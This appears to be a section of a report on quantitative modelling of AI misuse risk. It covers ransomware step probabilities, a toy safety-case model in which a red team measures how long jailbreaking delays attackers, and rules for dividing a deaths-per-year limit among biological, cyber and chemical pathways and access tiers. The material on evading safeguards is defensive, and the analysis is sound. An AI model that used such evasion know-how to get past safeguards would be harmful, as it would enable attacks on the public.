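Describing attackers by separate attributes is useful because real attackers are strong in some and weak in others. Zhang compares a radicalised graduate researcher, who works alone and has expertise and months to spare but almost no money, with a criminal group of five, which has money and some skill with AI but knows little about its targets and is in a hurry. Both could be called "moderately capable", but the researcher mainly needs help with planning, while the criminals need information, so testing how much a model helps one is a poor guide to how much it helps the other. A developer that tested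 its model only with second-year undergraduates could miss most of the help it gives the researcher.

However, the taxonomy is far too large to use as a list of pathways. Its tiers combine into 12,500 possible profiles, so a developer has to merge most of them. The attributes also describe only what actors can do. To estimate risk, the developer must know how many such people there are and how many would try to cause harm. The tiers also leave some ambiguity. For example, Zhang places the researcher in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models, although the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots.

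### Breaking an attack into estimates

Once a developer has its pathways, it can estimate them with the six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The steps are to choose the scenarios, break each into parts that somebody can estimate, estimate those parts without AI, choose evidence of what an AI system can do, ask experts how that ability would change each part, and combine the answers. For misuse, the parts fit into one formula:

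expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success.

The probability of success usually needs the most detail. In the scenario of a ransomware attack on a small company, the attackers have to get in (60%), run their code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), map the network (85%), spread through it (65%), collect data (90%), communicate with their own servers (90%), send the data out (85%) and encrypt the victim's files (80%). These are the most likely values without AI, and each assumes that the earlier steps have worked. Multiplying them gives a success rate of 6.4%. If AI made each step succeed 10% more often, the attack would succeed about 15% of the time, so help that looks minor at any one step can more than double the risk.

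A cybersecurity specialist reviewed each baseline. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, the team gave one of them twelve probabilities, three of which had been falsified along with their supporting reasons. He objected to all three. The test is welcome but small, and it shows only that this reviewer could spot planted errors.

The evidence about AI came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 security puzzles of the sort used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures ransomware attacks, so the team asked experts to estimate an attacker's chances with full access to a system that could solve a given puzzle and every easier one, but usually nothing harder. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and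 revised them.

Collecting expert estimates is slow because the small-company ransomware scenario alone has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

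To combine the estimates, the team used Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which events affect the probability of others. If an attack needs two steps, the network multiplies their probabilities. If an attacker can try two independent ways in, with chances of 50% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%. A more capable AI system can improve several steps of an attack at once, so the network links the benchmark score to each of those steps.

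In the last step, a computer simulates the yearly harm many times. For each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and calculates the harm. Each run uses only one expert's estimates so that it does not combine a high figure for attacks from one expert with a low figure for damage from another. The runs produce a range of yearly totals and an average.

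Calculating expected harm requires the average, which can be far above the most likely value. For quantities such as damage, the team estimates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost from $0.5 million to $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million. A developer that multiplied the most likely values together would understate expected harm whenever the ranges have long upper tails.

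### What the nine cyber scenarios showed

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. These estimates used benchmark scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, so they are already out of date. The largest proportional increase was in invoice fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts rated AI as already good at researching victims and writing personalised emails. Expected damage rose further, often substantially, for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

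The two apparent decreases, in state espionage and ransomware against large companies, may be partly due to how the model represented uncertainty. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers, which is possible, but they also gave much narrower ranges than those in the baseline. In the example above, cutting the top of the range from $10 million to $1.5 million reduces the average from $2.4 million to $1 million, even though the most likely value stays the same.

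The size of the increase depended heavily on who made the estimates. In the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound in the formula, so the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'. The team accept that the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

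Human judgement was not a reliable standard either. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but some barely did. The experts' average for total risk was also above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high outcomes accounted for much of the expected harm. A developer using such an average should check which answers produced those outcomes before giving the pathway a share of the risk limit.

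Murray's team advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful. These comparisons show that no single factor drove the increase across scenarios, which matters for any simpler model. Depending on the scenario, the main cause was that AI attracted more attackers, made attacks more likely to succeed, or raised the damage from each attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

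The estimates also leave out improvements to defenders' tools and limits on attackers' access to the AI system, both of which would reduce harm. They assume unrestricted access because jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's refusals) were common. The team suggests multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets such access. That probability varies with how people reach the model, so a cyber calculation from July 2026 treats each kind of access separately. But using a single probability means assuming that safeguards either stop an attacker or don't. In practice, many attackers could get through eventually, and the safeguards' main effect may be to make them give up first.

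### Attempts, success and damage

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore treat safeguards as adding time to a misuse attempt. Their model covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who try to cause large-scale harm along one pathway. It counts an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

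Let a be the expected number of attempts a year and D the expected damage from each success. Somebody who invests time t succeeds with probability p(t), which rises with t. People differ in how long they persist, so let f(t) describe how the time invested varies among them. Averaging p(t) over everyone who tries gives the chance that a typical attempt succeeds, and multiplying by the attempts and the damage gives the expected yearly harm:

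R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is a weighted average. If 90% of people give up while their chance is still zero and the other 10% reach a 1% chance, the average is 0.1%.

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again with it. The added risk, U, is the difference:

U = R<sub>with</sub> − R<sub>without</sub> = a × D × ∫ [p<sub>with</sub>(t) − p<sub>without</sub>(t)] f(t) dt.

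For the biological pathway in the running example, assume 20 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each success. Without the system, the average attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected toll is 20 × 0.001 × 1,000, or 20 deaths a year. With an unsafeguarded system, the chance rises to 0.4% and the expected toll to 80. The added risk of 60 deaths a year is six times the limit of 10 for all misuse, so the developer can't release this system without safeguards, however it divides the limit among pathways.

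The model's printed equation for the risk without an assistant mistakenly uses the success curve for an unsafeguarded assistant. By definition, it should use the curve with no assistant. Anyone who followed the printed equation would compare the unsafeguarded system with itself, get 80 − 80, and conclude that it added no risk. With safeguards in place, the calculated added risk would usually be negative.

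The example's inputs would be hard to establish in practice. A baseline of 20 deaths a year means a successful attack about once every 50 years. Fifty years without such an attack would fit the assumed rate of 2% a year, but would also be reasonably consistent with 6%. At 6%, the baseline would be 60 deaths a year, and if the system still quadrupled the chance of success, the added risk would be 180 deaths a year rather than 60. Historical data can therefore rule out very high baselines without showing whether the estimate is right to within a factor of three.

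### How safeguards shift the curve

To measure the delay from safeguards, Clymer and colleagues would have experts on the pathway write a set of harmful requests. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each member spends on evasion and how helpful the answers are compared with those of a model without safeguards. To make this test easier to run, the developer tests account bans separately and converts each ban into extra time. Red-team members should be at least as skilled and well resourced as the novices they stand in for, and need a strong incentive to succeed. But they can't break the law to get a new account, so experts have to adjust for attackers who would.

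Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day when nothing gets in the way. Reaching r requests then takes r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p<sub>safeguarded</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>unsafeguarded</sub>(r/Q).

Safeguards that slow attackers down shift the curve of success probability against time to the right. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers to have a 1% chance of success, has no chance with fewer, and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days. If half of those who try persist that long, the average chance of success across everyone who tries is 0.5%. If safeguards add 60 days of work and only one person in ten persists for all 90 days, the average falls to 0.1%. The safeguards have then cut the risk by 80%, even though a patient attacker can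 still get every answer.

An average delay can be misleading. If half of the attackers find a working jailbreak immediately and the others need 120 extra days, the average delay is still 60 days. Those with the jailbreak finish on day 30, as before, and half of them keep trying that long. The average chance of success is therefore at least 0.25%, not 0.1%. This is why Clymer and colleagues treat the evasion time as a distribution, and why a developer should pay close attention to its red team's fastest members. Delays can also shrink after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working throughout deployment, and they simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards to see how quickly a developer must respond.

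If the delay is long enough, the shifted curve can fall below the curve for people with no assistant. The formula then implies that having the system makes attackers worse off, because they waste months trying to jailbreak it. Some might waste that time, but others would give up on the assistant and continue without it. A cautious developer would use the higher of the two curves at each point, so that the added risk is never negative.

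Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that nobody succeeds in two weeks or less. Among the 272 US terrorism cases that Zhang uses to set the time tiers, one in five involved no more than ten days of planning. Most terrorist plots are much simpler than making a biological weapon, so the assumption is more reasonable for biology than for an attack that needs only a few answers from the AI model. Another assumption is that novices ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. A third is that they gain nothing from asking more questions each day, which would be false for an attacker who ran many requests in parallel. The toy model also treats attempts as independent, but expected deaths can be added across attempts whether or not they are, just as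 they can across pathways.

The assumption most likely to understate added risk is that the assistant affects only the time an attacker needs, and not the number of attempts or the damage from each success. The cyber study found that AI could increase both. In the biological example, if the unsafeguarded system also led ten more people a year to try, there would be 30 attempts, each with a 0.4% chance of success, and 120 expected deaths. The added risk would be 100 deaths a year instead of 60, even though the system would help each person no more than before. Capability tests and red-teaming don't measure how many more people would try because a more capable model was available, so a developer has to estimate that separately.

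## Rules for dividing the limit among pathways

Without safeguards, the invented developer's system would add 60 deaths a year through biological attacks. Suppose the same method gives 30 for cyberattacks and 10 for chemical attacks, for a total of 100, ten times the limit. The limit allows 10 deaths a year, and the developer reserves 1 of them for unlisted pathways and estimation error, which leaves 9 to divide among the three pathways. Any three shares that add up to 9 would stay within the limit, so the developer needs a rule for choosing them.

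### Equal and proportional shares

The simplest rule gives each pathway the same share, here 3 deaths a year. The developer doesn't need to estimate risks or costs first, so it can announce the shares before testing begins. However, the rule ignores differences between pathways. Safeguards have to cut biological risk by a factor of 20 but chemical risk by a factor of only 3.3. Equal shares can also leave part of the limit unused. A fourth pathway that added only 0.5 deaths a year without safeguards would get a share of 2.25 and use at most 0.5 of it, while the other three shares would drop from 3 to 2.25 each.

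The developer can instead set the shares in proportion to unsafeguarded risk. That gives 5.4 to biological attacks, 2.7 to cyberattacks and 0.9 to chemical attacks, so every pathway's risk has to fall by the same factor of about 11. This suits a developer that uses the same classifiers and account checks for every topic, because it can aim for one standard of protection. But the most dangerous pathway gets the largest share only because it was the most dangerous before safeguards. Errors in the risk estimates also distort the shares. If the true biological figure were 180 rather than 60, the rule would give 7.4 to biological attacks and leave 1.2 for cyberattacks and 0.4 for chemical attacks.

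### How regulators divided limits for aircraft and rockets

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours for large aircraft came from using both rules in turn. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They therefore allowed one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours from all such faults together, in proportion to the faults' share of past accidents.

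Engineers could not tell whether an aircraft met that total until they had analysed all its systems together, which proved onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions (dangerous effects on the aircraft, each of which several combinations of faults might cause) and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the European counterpart of the FAA's guidance, calls the figure of about 100 arbitrary.

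Fixed shares offer an AI developer the same convenience, since the biology team can finish its work without waiting for the cyber team. But the shares add up to the overall limit only if the number of pathways matches the number assumed when the shares were set. If aircraft shares assume 100 failure conditions, an aircraft with 300, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended accident rate, and one with 60 would leave 40% of the allowance unused.

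The FAA also warns against relying on the number alone. Designers must ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. If experience indicates that a failure condition can happen, a low calculated probability isn't enough to make it acceptable. The FAA keeps the figures because aircraft built to them, with fail-safe designs, have had an acceptable safety record in service, but it doesn't treat the figures as goals for the accident rate. AI developers have no comparable record, so they have more reason to check that the assumed number of pathways is right.

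For rocket launches, by contrast, the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 expected casualties per million launches, with a single limit of 100 per million on their total. The old rule would have rejected a launch with risks of 50, 5 and 5 per million, a total of 60, but allowed one with risks of 30, 30 and 30, a total of 90. The FAA expected the change to save $8.3 million to $16.7 million because operators would request, and officials would process, fewer waivers.

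Pooling works for rockets because analysts can calculate all three risks in the same unit before each launch. If an AI developer's teams could reliably do the same for misuse pathways, the developer could use the shares as planning targets and compare only the total with the limit. Fixed shares are more useful when teams work separately or when one pathway's estimate arrives long after the others.

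The 2016 rule also replaced the FAA's single limit for the launch and reentry of reusable vehicles with a separate limit for each. It kept one limit for suborbital flights, where descent directly follows ascent. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risk, objected that a vehicle could fail its health check in orbit and later fall back uncontrolled, a risk that neither limit would cover. The FAA agreed that it doesn't regulate this risk, since the law lets it license only deliberate reentries. An AI developer can create similar gaps when it divides a limit. If it sets separate shares for cyber and chemical misuse, for example, it has to decide which share covers an attack on a chemical plant's computers. Otherwise the cyber and chemical teams may both leave it out.

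### Shares that cost the least

Equal and proportional shares both ignore how hard each risk is to reduce. Suppose that cutting the risk on pathway i from u<sub>i</sub> to x<sub>i</sub> imposes a burden of c<sub>i</sub> × ln(u<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>i</sub>), where ln is the natural logarithm and the burden could be money, staff time or honest requests that the system refuses. Every halving of a pathway's risk then adds the same burden, about 0.69 × c<sub>i</sub>, whether the risk falls from 60 to 30 or from 6 to 3. Let c be 3 for biology, 5 for cyber and 1 for chemistry, so that a halving adds about 2.1, 3.5 and 0.7 respectively.

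The developer wants the lowest total cost for shares that add up to 9. The standard method is to attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to any departure from that total:

L = Σ c<sub>i</sub> ln(u<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>i</sub>) + λ(Σ x<sub>i</sub> − 9).

At the minimum, a tiny change in any share leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each x<sub>i</sub> is zero:

−c<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>i</sub> + λ = 0, which gives x<sub>i</sub> = c<sub>i</sub>/λ.

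The shares are therefore proportional to c. Since the three values of c happen to add up to 9, λ is 1 and the shares are 3, 5 and 1. These shares give a minimum rather than a maximum because each further death avoided on a pathway costs more than the one before.

| Rule | Biological | Cyber | Chemical | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 | 21.7 |
| Proportional shares | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
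| Least total cost | 3 | 5 | 1 | 20.2 |

The ratio c<sub>i</sub>/x<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which cost rises as the developer removes more risk from a pathway. With equal shares, that rate is 1.67 per death for cyber and 0.33 for chemistry. The developer can save money by relaxing the cyber share slightly and tightening the chemical share by the same amount, and it can keep doing so until the rates are equal. (The matching totals for equal and proportional shares are a coincidence.)

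The unsafeguarded risks don't affect the least-cost shares. If the unsafeguarded biological risk were 120 instead of 60, the developer would pay about 2.1 more to bring it down to 3, but 3 would still be the least-cost share. A safeguard that protects every pathway doesn't change the shares either. Suppose a better identity check costs 4 and halves all three risks. Halving them separately would cost 6.2, so the check is worth buying, and it lowers the total cost to 18.0. The exception is a pathway whose unsafeguarded risk is already below its calculated share. It needs no further cuts, so the developer should divide the unused part of its share among the other pathways.

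The developer doesn't have to know every team's costs to find these shares. It can announce a price for each expected death and let each team choose the level of risk that minimises its safeguard costs plus the charge. At a price of 0.5, the teams would ask for 6, 10 and 2, which is twice what is available. At a price of 2, they would ask for only half of it. At 1, they would ask for exactly 9. Williams and Ono (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement*, develop a market-based method of this kind for groups of vehicles and other systems that share a risk limit. (Tatonnement is an economist's term for adjusting a price until demand matches supply.)

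In the example, the least-cost rule saves only about 7%, much less than the uncertainty in the risk estimates. The saving grows when costs differ more between pathways. If c were 20 for cyber, equal shares would cost 56.2 and least-cost shares 42.9. But real safeguards rarely follow a smooth cost curve, since a developer may be able to buy one classifier or two but nothing in between.

The cyber pathway gets the largest share because its safeguards are the most expensive. One objection of principle is that people who depend on vulnerable hospitals and power grids then bear more risk because they cost more to protect. A separate limit for each group can restrain this extra risk. The rule can also reward neglect, since a company that never invested in cyber safeguards will find further cuts in risk expensive and can use that expense to justify a larger cyber share.

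### Moving unused risk from one pathway to another

Engineers who plan routes for aircraft and spacecraft also have to divide a risk limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small self-flying aircraft whose passenger will accept at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Planning software can use the union bound to divide that chance among the steps of the flight. Some earlier methods gave each step the same share, which Ono and colleagues consider too conservative. The aircraft needs almost none of its share over open country, but a small share near the storm forces it into a wide detour.

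In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams proposed adjusting the shares in rounds. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes a version in which the software fixes the shares, finds the plan with the best objective value that satisfies them, and checks which limits the plan reaches. It then moves part of the unused allowance from the other limits to those, and solves the problem again. It stops when the objective value no longer changes much. In a simulation in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), equal shares left the true risk far below the allowance, while iterative allocation brought it close to the allowance over the whole route.

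An AI developer could apply the same idea. Suppose only one chemical safeguard is available, and it brings chemical risk down to 1. With equal shares, 2 of the 3 deaths allowed for chemical attacks go unused. In each round, the developer takes back half of the unused amount and splits it equally between the other two pathways. The shares, with chemical last, move from 3, 3, 3 to 3.5, 3.5, 2, then to 3.75, 3.75, 1.5, and eventually settle at 4, 4, 1. The total cost falls from 22.8 to 20.5. It doesn't reach 20.2 because the procedure moves only unused risk, so it can't shift any between the biological and cyber pathways, which both use their full shares.

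The original method has to start from a plan that already meets every limit. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) instead reallocates unused risk to the limits that the plan still breaks. Similarly, a developer whose biological risk was 3.5 against a share of 3 could cover the extra 0.5 with the unused part of its chemical share and still keep the total within 9.

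However, unused risk offers some protection if the estimate for a pathway is too low. Route planners can remove this slack with some confidence because they usually have a good model of wind and steering error, but a developer's estimates of misuse are much weaker. Once the developer has moved all the slack to where it saves money, every pathway sits at its limit and only the reserve is left to cover errors in the estimates.

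### Irreversible harms and lost benefits

A developer may want a smaller share for a pathway that could lead to irreversible or very large harm. One argument is that large disasters cause damage not included in death counts. Another is that the developer can correct only some mistakes in setting shares. If harm from cyberattacks exceeds its share, the developer may see more incidents within months and tighten its safeguards. But a biological share could be ten times too large for decades without anyone noticing, and the first sign might be an epidemic.

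The extra caution may add little to the total cost. If the developer caps the biological share at 2 instead of 3 and divides the other 7 between cyber and chemistry at the least cost (5.8 and 1.2), the total cost rises from 20.2 to 20.5. The result depends on the cost curves, but it shows that a developer can get most of the savings without following the least-cost rule exactly.

A smaller share doesn't limit the size of the worst event, so the developer also needs an exceedance limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the probability of other harms. The FAA's rule against catastrophic single faults is one such guarantee. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for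 AI, but acknowledge that they are hard to provide because developers can't inspect a trained model the way engineers inspect a design. For now, a developer could require that no single safeguard failure opens the biological pathway. This would be weaker than a proof, but it would add protection against single failures, which a share of expected deaths can't provide.

A different rule gives larger shares to pathways whose underlying capabilities do more good. Cyber skills help defenders find flaws, and knowledge of biology helps people develop medicines, so a small share for either pathway can stop useful work. The rule should use the benefit lost when the developer reduces a pathway's share, rather than the capability's total benefit. A biology assistant could be worth billions of dollars, yet strict safeguards might block only a few of its useful answers.

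That loss belongs in the cost curve. If refusing legitimate biology questions raises c for biology from 3 to 6, the least-cost shares become 4.5 for biology, 3.75 for cyber and 0.75 for chemistry. Judging how much the benefits should count is difficult, because the developer earns revenue from them and so has a reason to overstate them, and the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. The FAA lists the benefits of spaceflight among the factors it will consider when it reviews its overall risk limit. Benefits are better considered at that stage, because a regulator can then weigh them in public.

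### How large the reserve should be

The reserve has to cover two things: pathways nobody has listed, and estimates that are too low. If the listed shares add up to S, the estimates could be too low by a factor of k, and unlisted pathways could add m deaths a year, then the developer needs

k × S + m ≤ 10, so S can be at most (10 − m)/k.

The developer's reserve of 1 covers one death a year from unlisted pathways only if the estimates for the listed ones aren't too low. The table keeps m at 1 and shows what happens as the possible error in those estimates grows.

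| Estimates could be too low by a factor of | Deaths left to divide | Reserve | Lowest total cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 9 | 1 | 20.2 |
| 1.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 41.0 |

Errors this large are common even in estimates of rocket failure. The FAA reports that two equally valid methods for SpaceX's third Falcon 9 mission gave failure probabilities that differed by about 40% for part of the flight. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid estimates for one mission ranged from under 2% to over 4%. For a new rocket with two successful flights and no failures, the FAA's standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, with about a one-in-five chance that the true figure is at least twice as high. AI developers have much less evidence to work with. In the cyber study by Murray's team, the human and simulated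 experts' estimates of the increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. With an error that large, the reserve would take up almost the whole limit.

The FAA drew the opposite conclusion from its uncertainty. It states the launch limit to one significant figure, so a calculated risk of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA complained that this raised the effective limit by half. The FAA replied that no analysis is precise enough to distinguish 100 in a million from 149. That is true, but it is equally a reason to aim below 100. ACTA had suggested writing the limit as 9 in 100,000, which would have kept calculated risks below 95 in a million. Since the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, uncertainty should count against the developer.

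The developer should also avoid counting the same caution twice. An average over a realistic range of estimates already reflects the chance that the risk is high, so the reserve should cover errors that the range misses, such as every expert making the same mistake. If a team has replaced its average with a deliberately high figure, the developer can use a smaller k for that pathway.

Unlisted pathways are harder to allow for because the developer has built no safeguards specifically for them. In the example of two teams, the lists covered 46 pathways and missed about four. If the missing pathways were as dangerous on average as the listed ones, they would add about 9% to the deaths expected without safeguards. When the listed pathways account for 100 deaths a year, the missing ones would add about 9, almost the entire limit. A reserve of 1 death a year is enough only if the missing pathways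 are much less dangerous or if general safeguards, such as account bans, remove most of their risk.

Regulators can cover unlisted hazards in other ways. According to the online US federal regulations (eCFR), the collective risk limit for reentries covers debris, toxic release and blast, and the FAA's Administrator assesses any other hazard case by case. This works when somebody spots the hazard before reentry. The aircraft regulators' assumption of 100 failure conditions can act as a hidden reserve, because an aircraft with fewer leaves part of the limit for conditions that engineers have missed.

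The developer should decide in advance what it may use the reserve for. If it discovers a new pathway that adds 0.6 deaths a year after safeguards, it can take 0.6 from the reserve, but the remaining 0.4 then has to cover all the pathways still undiscovered. It should reduce the other shares until the reserve is large enough again. It shouldn't use the reserve to cover a listed pathway that has exceeded its share, because this would leave less of the limit for unknown pathways without making them any less likely.

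### Methods that measure contributions to a total

Banks also need to know how much of their overall risk comes from each part of the business. One method, Euler attribution, asks how the total responds to a small change in one part. If raising the harm on one pathway by 1% raises the total by 0.4%, the pathway accounts for 40% of the total. For a risk measure R that doubles when every harm doubles, a theorem of Leonhard Euler guarantees that the contributions add up:

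R = Σ x<sub>i</sub> × ∂R/∂x<sub>i</sub>.

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the scale of the harm on pathway i, and ∂R/∂x<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which the total rises with it. The method adds nothing for expected deaths, because each pathway's contribution is its own expected deaths. It is more useful for measures that focus on bad years. Suppose biological attacks kill 1,000 people in 0.3% of years and nobody in the rest, while cyberattacks kill five people and chemical attacks one person every year. Biology accounts for 3 of the 9 expected deaths, but in the worst 1% of years it accounts for 300 of the average 306 deaths. A developer that looked only at shares of expected deaths would miss that biology accounts for almost all deaths in the worst years.

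Shapley attribution is useful when pathways interact. It adds the pathways one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one increases the total. Suppose a system that helps only with cyberattacks adds 4 deaths a year, one that helps only with chemical attacks adds 1, and one that helps with both adds 8, because some attackers need both kinds of help to sabotage chemical plants. The cyber pathway adds 4 deaths if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5.5. The same calculation gives 2.5 for the chemical pathway. The method counts the 3 deaths that require both kinds of help only once and splits them equally between the pathways. However, it requires an estimate for every combination of pathways, and ten pathways have 1,024 combinations.

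Neither method sets a limit. In the running example, both would divide 100 unsafeguarded deaths into 60, 30 and 10, but neither would show that 100 is too many. A developer could scale those contributions down to fit within the limit of 9, but that would be the proportional rule again, with the same weaknesses. The methods are better suited to showing which pathway to work on after the developer has chosen a limit on other grounds.

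*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a risk limit among the components of an AI system rather than among routes to harm. The total risk budget is the sum of separate budgets for datasets, hardware and models. Software monitors the system's inputs and outputs, estimates the current risk from each component, and changes how the system uses the components if one's risk is too high. Separate budgets are stricter than a limit on the total alone. If each budget is 3, a system with component risks of 4, 2 and 2 exceeds one budget, even though its total risk of 8 is below the total budget of 9.

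Datasets, hardware and models aren't misuse pathways because they have no actor, target or method of attack. A biological attack may depend on all three, since the model learned biology from a dataset and runs on hardware. Removing any one of them could prevent the attack, so there is no natural way to divide the resulting deaths among them. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge part of this problem. They call the split operational and don't claim that the components cause harm independently or that the system's behaviour reveals a unique division.

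Their approach could still help a developer monitor its system after release, for example by detecting a change in behaviour after it adds a new dataset. It would be much less useful for measuring a biological pathway's share, because the monitor can't detect most of the steps between a conversation and an attack. A developer that used both divisions would also have to keep them separate, because adding a model's budget to a cyber share could count the same deaths twice.

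### How teams can enlarge their shares

When shares depend on a list or an estimate, whoever supplies it has a reason to distort it. Equal shares are the easiest to exploit. If the cyber team splits its pathway into ransomware and sabotage, the developer has four pathways, each with a share of 2.25 deaths a year. Cyber's total rises from 3 to 4.5, while biology and chemistry lose 0.75 each. Merging categories also changes the shares. Anthropic and OpenAI both group biological and chemical threats together. If the invented developer did the same, that group and cyber would each get 4.5, even if the developer did not intend to favour cyber.

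In these examples, the total stays at 9. Splitting does more damage when each pathway gets a fixed allowance, like the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft, because every new pathway raises the total allowed. The FAA guards against this by having engineers add up the probabilities of all fault combinations that lead to the same failure condition. In its worked example, seven combinations add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight-hour, within the limit. If each had its own allowance of one in a billion, the probability of that failure condition could reach seven in a billion. An AI developer can do something similar by defining its main pathways by the kind of harm and counting the methods of attack within each pathway.

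Splitting a pathway in two doesn't increase its share under the proportional rule, since two cyber pathways with 15 unsafeguarded deaths each would still get 2.7 between them. Under the least-cost rule, splitting increases the share only if a team claims the full cost of the same safeguard on both new pathways. The team could also exaggerate the cost. If it persuaded the developer that c for cyber was 10 instead of 5, its share would rise from 5 to 6.4. Charging teams for the risk they use weakens the incentive to exaggerate, because a team that asks for more than it needs pays for the excess.

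Under the proportional rule, a team gets a larger share of the limit by inflating its estimate of deaths without safeguards. If the cyber team reports 60 deaths instead of 30, its share rises from 2.7 to about 4.2, while biology's falls from 5.4 to 4.2 and chemistry's from 0.9 to 0.7. The rule therefore gives teams a reason to overstate risk without safeguards, in addition to the usual worry that they will understate risk with safeguards.

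A reviewer can guard against this by requiring the same assumptions in both estimates. If the cyber team doubles its unsafeguarded figure by assuming twice as many attackers, it must also assume twice as many when it estimates the risk with safeguards. For a pathway that had just met its old share of 2.7, that estimate would rise to 5.4, above its new share of 4.2, so the team would be worse off. The team can still cheat by exaggerating only how often attackers succeed without safeguards, so the reviewer should look most closely at inputs that affect one estimate but not the other.

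## Dividing a pathway's share among user groups and kinds of access

The least-cost rule gave cyberattacks a share of 5 deaths a year. That share has to cover everyone who could carry out a cyberattack with the model's help. A stranger with a free account faces refusals and classifiers, a vetted security company faces fewer of them, and a thief with a copy of the weights can remove them all. The developer needs a separate share for each kind of access, because a few thousand people with fewer restrictions can add as much risk as millions of ordinary users.

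### Who can reach the model and which safeguards remain

| Kind of access | Who can use the model | What still protects against misuse | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | Anyone with an account | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | Yes |
| Vetted access | People and organisations that pass identity and eligibility checks | The checks, monitoring, contracts and bans; fewer refusals on approved topics | Yes |
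| Internal use | The developer's staff, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Access controls and monitoring; some staff may work without refusals | Yes |
| Stolen weights | The thief and anyone who gets a copy from the thief | Nothing that a skilled user can't remove | No |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download and run them | Nothing that a skilled user can't remove | No |

With vetted access, the developer checks the person more closely and the person's requests less closely, so that an honest penetration tester (someone a company pays to break into its systems) can work without constant refusals. An attacker who gets through the checks also faces fewer refusals.

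Developers have equally little control over stolen and openly released weights, but different people get access to the model. A thief may keep the copy secret or sell it to other criminals, so theft helps attackers and hardly anyone else. An open release also helps defenders and researchers.

### The three parts of the cyber share

For anyone who uses an account, the formula for expected harm becomes

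added deaths = malicious or compromised accounts × probability of success × deaths per success.

The probability is the increase over the same attackers' chance of success without the model, and each account stands for one attacker who makes one serious attempt a year. People who steal the model's weights don't need accounts, so the developer multiplies the yearly chance of a theft by the number of deaths it would lead to.

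| Kind of access | Accounts | Malicious or compromised | Probability of success | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10 million | 10 | 0.25% | 80 | 2 |
| Vetted | 20,000 | 1 | 2.5% | 80 | 2 |
| Stolen weights | None | 1% yearly chance of theft | Included in the next figure | 100 expected deaths if a theft happens | 1 |

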